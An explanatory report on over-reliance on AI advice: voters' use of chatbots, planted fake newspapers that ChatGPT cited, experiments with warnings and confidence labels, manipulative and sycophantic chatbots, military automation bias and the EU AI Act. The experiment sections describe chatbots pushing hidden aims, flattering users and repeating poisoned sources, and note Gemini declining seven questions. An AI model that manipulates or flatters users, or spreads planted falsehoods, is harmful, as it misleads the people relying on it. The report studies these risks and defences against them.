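In a September poll by the research centre AP-NORC, 21% of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterms (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In an October survey by the Pew Research Center, 8% said they were using chatbots for election information (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Pew's figure is lower at least partly because it leaves out other kinds of AI and people who only planned to use it.

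Most of these voters may depend on one company. Between 70% and 85% of people who asked AI models about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT, according to Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, which draws on the firm's own commercial data. If the same is true of the 8% in Pew's survey, about 6% or 7% of adults got election information from ChatGPT. That is a small part of the electorate, but a single change to ChatGPT could reach all of them.

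Relying on AI systems for voting information was risky even without an attacker. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes tests of seven AI services with common voter questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), which presents the research in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that one in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

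Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The researchers said they had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results.

Nothing in the findings suggests that anyone caused these errors on purpose, but many people can still be given the same wrong answer. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. If it gave everyone who asked the same dates, all the voters who waited until the last day would have been too late. Someone who deliberately planted a false date would do the same harm and could choose the district.

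### How fakes make people doubt the truth

Exploitation can also cause under-trust, because people who have seen convincing fakes have reason to doubt real warnings and images. Suppose someone sends fake flood alerts identical to official ones. The man by the river should leave when the chance of a flood is above 2%, and a genuine alert means a 10% chance. If half the alerts he gets are fake, an alert still means at least a 5% chance, so he should go. He might be right to stay only if more than four in five are fake. But he went back to bed after one false alarm from the official system, so a single fake might be enough to make him stay.

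An attacker may be able to get people to ignore a warning by making them unsure whether the channel is genuine, without convincing them that the warning is false. The evidence on tornado warnings suggests that most people tolerate honest false alarms fairly well, but they may be less forgiving when they learn that someone has impersonated the weather service.

Tools that detect fakes can add to the doubt. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 photographs of a disaster are fake, and that a detector flags 80% of the fakes and 5% of the real ones. It will flag 80 fakes and 45 real photographs, so more than a third of the photographs it flags will be real. One of those real photographs could show the blocked road that the woman fleeing the wildfire needs to avoid.

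People can also exploit the doubt to deny real evidence, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians gained support by dismissing a true scandal report as misinformation when people read it, but generally not when they saw a video. The researchers collected their data before realistic AI video was common, so video may now give less protection against such denials.

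### What limits the danger?

An attack that reaches many people is hard to keep secret. Suppose each misled person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing and reporting the attack. If it misleads 100 people, there is a 90% chance that nobody reports it. If it misleads 10,000, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Large attacks may therefore be short-lived, as the change to Grok was, while a false answer about one town or one company could last for months. But some errors do their harm before anyone can correct them. For example, false evacuation advice could kill people within a few hours.

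Detection helps only if the company then fixes the problem. After OpenAI responded to questions about the fake local newspapers, NPR gave ChatGPT one of its earlier prompts five more times, and ChatGPT cited one of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, every time. Google said it had found a policy violation and taken "swift action".

Competing systems also limit an attack's reach. Google's Gemini cited none of the fake newspapers, although it declined to answer seven of the questions. The AI summaries in Google's search results didn't mention the newspapers either. A voter who used both ChatGPT and Gemini might have noticed that their answers differed. Competition gives less protection against a falsehood that dominates the available sources, because every system that searches the web may find it. It also doesn't protect someone who asks only one assistant.

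Most people have other sources too, such as a state election website that lists voting dates. But the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to official state election websites less than half the time.

The owner of an AI system who wants to change people's views may have few chances to bring them up naturally, as in the eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion. Planted falsehoods and invented software packages avoid this problem because the victim raises the subject. A false telephone number may appear in very few conversations, but the users who see it have asked for a number and probably intend to call it.

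## What makes people's reliance on AI more accurate?

Someone about to call a refund desk needs a way to tell a fake phone number from a real one. If people become more suspicious of every number a chatbot gives them, fraudsters will cheat fewer of them, but fewer will reach the real refund desk. Many remedies for over-reliance similarly risk making people reject good advice. The table shows two hypothetical warnings that both halve the share of wrong advice people follow.

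| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Warning A | 50% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Warning B | 75% | 30% | 1.2 |

A warning can make people accept less AI advice, whether right or wrong, or it can help them tell right advice from wrong. An experiment in which all the advice is wrong can't show which effect a warning has. A warning that only makes people accept less advice may still be worth using where most advice is wrong, or where following wrong advice does far more harm than missing right advice.

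Research on remedies has had mixed results. In their review, Raees and Papangelis counted seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative ones and six cases with no explicit effect.

### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it marks as 80% certain are right 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make it useful, because an AI that is right 80% of the time can mark every answer 80% and be perfectly calibrated without showing users which answers to doubt. Suppose instead that it accurately marks three-quarters of its answers 95% and the rest 35%. It is still right 80% of the time, but a user who gets 60% right alone, on easy and hard cases alike, can replace the answers marked 35% with their own and be right about 86% of the time.

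Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues' 2026 AI conference paper, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when confidence labels mislead. The researchers gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time, and answered again. The confidence label was high for right advice and low for wrong advice in eight puzzles, the reverse in seven, and medium in the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with the accurate labels and by 2 points with the misleading ones.

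The published odds give a rough idea of why. With good labels, people who had first answered wrongly accepted right advice a little under two-thirds of the time, and people who had first answered correctly gave in to wrong advice about one time in eight. With misleading labels, the first rate was about one in seven and the second was nearly one in three. *d*′ is therefore about 1.5 with good labels. With misleading labels it is negative, meaning that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice.

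Real displays will probably help less, because the good labels in this experiment were never wrong. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

Companies may have little commercial reason to make an AI's confidence labels accurate. On a four-point scale, participants rated the advice 2.48 for usefulness when the label showed high confidence and 1.87 when it showed low confidence. The label's accuracy mattered much less, with ratings of 2.21 when it was a good guide and 2.09 when it was not.

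Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for the language models behind chatbots than for older predictive systems. A display that just repeated a chatbot's stated confidence could easily resemble the misleading labels.

### Telling people to be sceptical

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau tested a stronger version in their experiment with shapes and fake images. They told all 131 participants that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that these errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was useful for spotting the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

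Advice improved the sceptical group's sensitivity at the task slightly less than the other group's, by 0.85 compared with 0.89, but this difference may be due to chance. The sceptical group gained 0.13 less than the other group from right advice, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and lost 0.07 less from wrong advice, which could be due to chance.

About four-fifths of the advice was right, so general suspicion could do more harm than good. If a person disagrees with an AI 100 times and the AI is right in 80 of those cases, rejecting an extra 5% of its advice, regardless of quality, loses four right answers and avoids one mistake. The same suspicion would help if the adviser were usually wrong.

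### Explanations and forced first answers

Explanations seem to help when they make errors easier to find. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem. If the chatbot linked to the county's list of closed roads, the woman fleeing the wildfire could check its answer in seconds, while a paragraph on why the road is usually the fastest would give her more to read without helping her check whether it was open.

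Explanations can also mislead. Fregosi and colleagues describe earlier research in which explanations made wrong advice seem reliable, and other research in which poor explanations led people to reject correct advice. Citations made wrong advice seem reliable to the physicians described above.

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by requiring their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong than when they only saw an explanation. But people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome.

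According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing people to answer before they see the AI's advice works fairly reliably for single decisions, but three forcing methods failed in an experiment with 373 people making decisions about psychiatric risk. Having clinicians answer first also made no clear difference in *From Tool to Teammate*. Answering first may protect people from wrong advice but also anchor them to their own answer when the advice is right.

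The method also takes time. Suppose answering first adds two minutes to each case and prevents one serious error in every 50 cases. Preventing each error then takes 100 minutes, which is little time if the error could kill someone but a lot if it would only spoil a dinner. If the method also makes people reject correct advice in one case in 50, and that does equal harm, the extra time brings no net benefit. During an evacuation, a two-minute delay may itself be dangerous.

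### Warnings before a persuasive conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans in two studies. Participants discussed housing policy or another political topic with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Beforehand, some read that language models "can sound confident and persuasive, but their responses aren't always accurate or balanced". They also read that models make honest mistakes, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate.

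The warning cut the change in people's views by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points, which was an average reduction of about two points on a 100-point scale. In the second study, a more specific warning, which also revealed the side the chatbot would argue, worked no better than the general one.

Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which may be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand see so small a drop as a sign that the warning was at least somewhat targeted, but this is weak evidence because questionnaires about trust predict behaviour only loosely. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people who had read the warning would also resist accurate persuasion, such as a chatbot correcting a false belief, and they leave that to future work. Their warning could therefore resemble either A or B in the invented example.

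The effect of a warning seems to depend on what it reveals. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people who saw no label by 12.6 points and those who saw a prominent AI label by 13.1. Almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI, including at least 98% of those who saw no label. When people could also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a given position and hide that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

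Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, went further with an interface that pointed out manipulation as it happened. It highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve. Among 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice, those who used the interface shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim than those who didn't. The chatbot was manipulative in every conversation, so this experiment also didn't test how the interface would affect people's response to good advice. General trust in AI fell in both groups.

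In ordinary use, most conversations would presumably be honest, so false warnings from a manipulation detector could become a problem. If one reply in 100 were manipulative and the detector were as accurate as the hospital alarm described earlier, only about 15% of its warnings would be correct, and users might learn to ignore them.

Warnings have been less effective against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Labels warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but they remained about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The results are precise enough that an effect as large as the one Rauchfleisch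 and Jungherr found is unlikely.

One explanation is that people can discount an argument once they know its purpose, but flattery changes how they feel. The labels did not reduce participants' sense that the chatbot understood and cared about them. Labels may also do little in commerce. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people still chose a sponsored book after a warning.

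Practice may help people even when a label doesn't. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a role-playing exercise of about 15 minutes in which people learned how developers train language models. The exercise made them less susceptible to persuasive AI in several realistic scenarios without lowering their trust in AI. Neither their trust nor how they rated their own knowledge explained the effect, so it is unclear what they learned to do differently.

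### What military training suggests

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the US Army and Navy have long used similar automated air-defence systems in nearly opposite ways. The Army set its Patriot batteries to engage targets automatically by default, and critics faulted its training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. Operators came to trust the system without question, which contributed to the friendly-fire deaths of 2003. In some of those incidents, the system misidentified the target, and the person required to confirm it did so.

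The drills may also have given operators a poor sense of how likely a target was to be real. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days of the war included nine missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter and 41,000 friendly flights. If the system had mistaken only one in 1,000 of those flights for an enemy, it would have produced 41 false targets, compared with nine real attacks.

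The Navy's Aegis system relies more on human judgement, with several qualified sailors helping to identify each aircraft. Yet when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels, reported a descending military aircraft.

These cases suggest that training can make people more or less ready to accept a machine's output without making them better at judging it, but a few accidents in different conditions can't establish that. The West Point cadets did better than civilians at judging AI advice, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that they can't prove training was the cause. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards to make sure users understand a system's limits.

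### Preparing for a crisis

People who must act within minutes have little time to study a confidence score or look for manipulation, so much of the work has to happen beforehand. The table lists five preparations, all inferred from accidents, arithmetic or experiments in calmer settings. None of the studies described here tested them in a real emergency.

| Preparation | What it guards against | Basis |
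|---|---|---|
| Agreed action thresholds | Changing the rule under stress or after one false alarm | Inferred from costs and probabilities |
| Drills that include system failure | Unquestioning trust | Inferred, with support from experiments on feedback |
| An independent source of data | Errors that several systems share | Inferred from accidents |
| A date and time on every input | Old information that looks current | Inferred from Minab and Cal Fire's chatbot |
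| A named person with time and authority to refuse | Approval without a real check | Inferred from Minab |

A man who lives by a river could decide in summer to leave after any official flood alert. This rule would already allow for false alarms, so one in spring would give him no reason to change it. He would need the authorities to publish how often their alerts are correct and to tell him if that rate changes.

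An emergency office can help its staff by agreeing which AI outputs justify a phone call, a road closure or an evacuation. Written thresholds make it easier to notice when someone justifies an arrest with evidence that is only good enough for an inquiry.

Drills can give people the feedback they rarely get in real emergencies. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answer after each conversation relied much more on a good adviser than on a bad one. A drill might include a route along a closed road, or a false message that a warning is over. It should also include correct warnings that look wrong, such as a flood alert on a night when the water is low. Otherwise staff may learn only to reject the system's advice. Staff should know that failures are more common in the drill than in real use, or they may trust a good system too little afterwards.

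Organisers should record what people do in a drill as well as how much they say they trust the system. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that a fall in trust does not always bring an equal fall in reliance. They call for tests, under realistic stress, of confidence displays, prompts to consider disagreement, and reflection after errors.

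An independent source is valuable when it can contradict the AI. Hurricane forecasters compare several models with measurements from the storm, and the woman in the car had a radio. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 lacked its communications equipment, which was still in transit. British investigators concluded that this contributed to the accident, according to Brookings. The accident supports having a second source, but one case can't show how many mistakes a second source would prevent.

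Dates let people judge how far to rely on information that was once correct. If one road in ten changes between open and closed each hour during a fast-moving fire, only about 53% of the roads on a map will have kept the same status throughout the six hours after it was made. A route planner could exclude entries past a certain age to protect users who never check the date.

A reviewer who can reject an AI's recommendation needs enough time to check it. If a proper check takes five minutes, one reviewer can do 12 an hour. An office that sends that reviewer 60 cases an hour has in effect decided to leave most of them unchecked. It needs more reviewers, fewer cases, or a rule for choosing which cases to check. The reviewer also needs to know that a justified delay will not damage their career.

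### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses both over-reliance and manipulation, but some of the relevant rules do not yet apply.

| Rule | Requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Bans certain manipulative techniques | Applies since February 2025 |
| Article 50, on chatbots | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Applies since August 2026 |
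| Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of "automation bias". In the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, people in the sceptical group knew that the AI made mistakes but were no better at avoiding them, which suggests that awareness alone may achieve little.

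The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients, as well as several police uses. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Its human oversight duty probably wouldn't cover a general chatbot that someone asks for a way out of a wildfire. For some face-recognition systems, Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately, although countries can exempt the police. Two people comparing the same similar faces may still make the same mistake.

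Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that secretly promoted one e-book over an equally good one would probably not meet the harm condition, but one that deceived a seriously ill person into avoiding treatment might. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in similarly harmful ways.

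Article 50 requires roughly the same disclosure that had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to identify their sponsors but do not cover chatbots. Under their proposal, a chatbot would have to disclose the goal its operator had given it. Because a dishonest operator could misreport this goal, they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

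### Does oversight blame the wrong person?

Critics object that human oversight can make people answerable for errors they cannot detect. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military AI, argues that brittle or opaque systems are a problem with design rather than with operators. The conditions for overseeing a system are largely fixed by the time a military uses it.

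People can easily mistake a design problem for a user's carelessness, as Tesla's Autopilot shows. In the first fatal American crash, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. But American regulators later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add stronger alerts and controls, though drivers could still ignore some of the changes, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita.

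Kahn replies that people should remain responsible, but that organisations must give them workable conditions through testing, clear doctrine and training. Those conditions can include less direct control. American F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can, but they monitor the launch and remain responsible for the flight. ARI wants systems certified before a military awards a contract, so that buyers learn where a system fails while they can still demand changes.

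Article 14 partly answers the objection by making providers responsible for designing systems that people can oversee. A companion rule, also postponed, requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation could formally meet these requirements and still have overseers who miss nearly every error.

An organisation can test how well people oversee an AI system by planting errors in its output and counting how many they catch under normal working conditions. It should also count how much correct output they reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. If the overseers catch only five of 100 planted errors, it would be unfair to blame one of them for missing the next real one. The organisation would need to give them better evidence or stop treating their approval as a safeguard.
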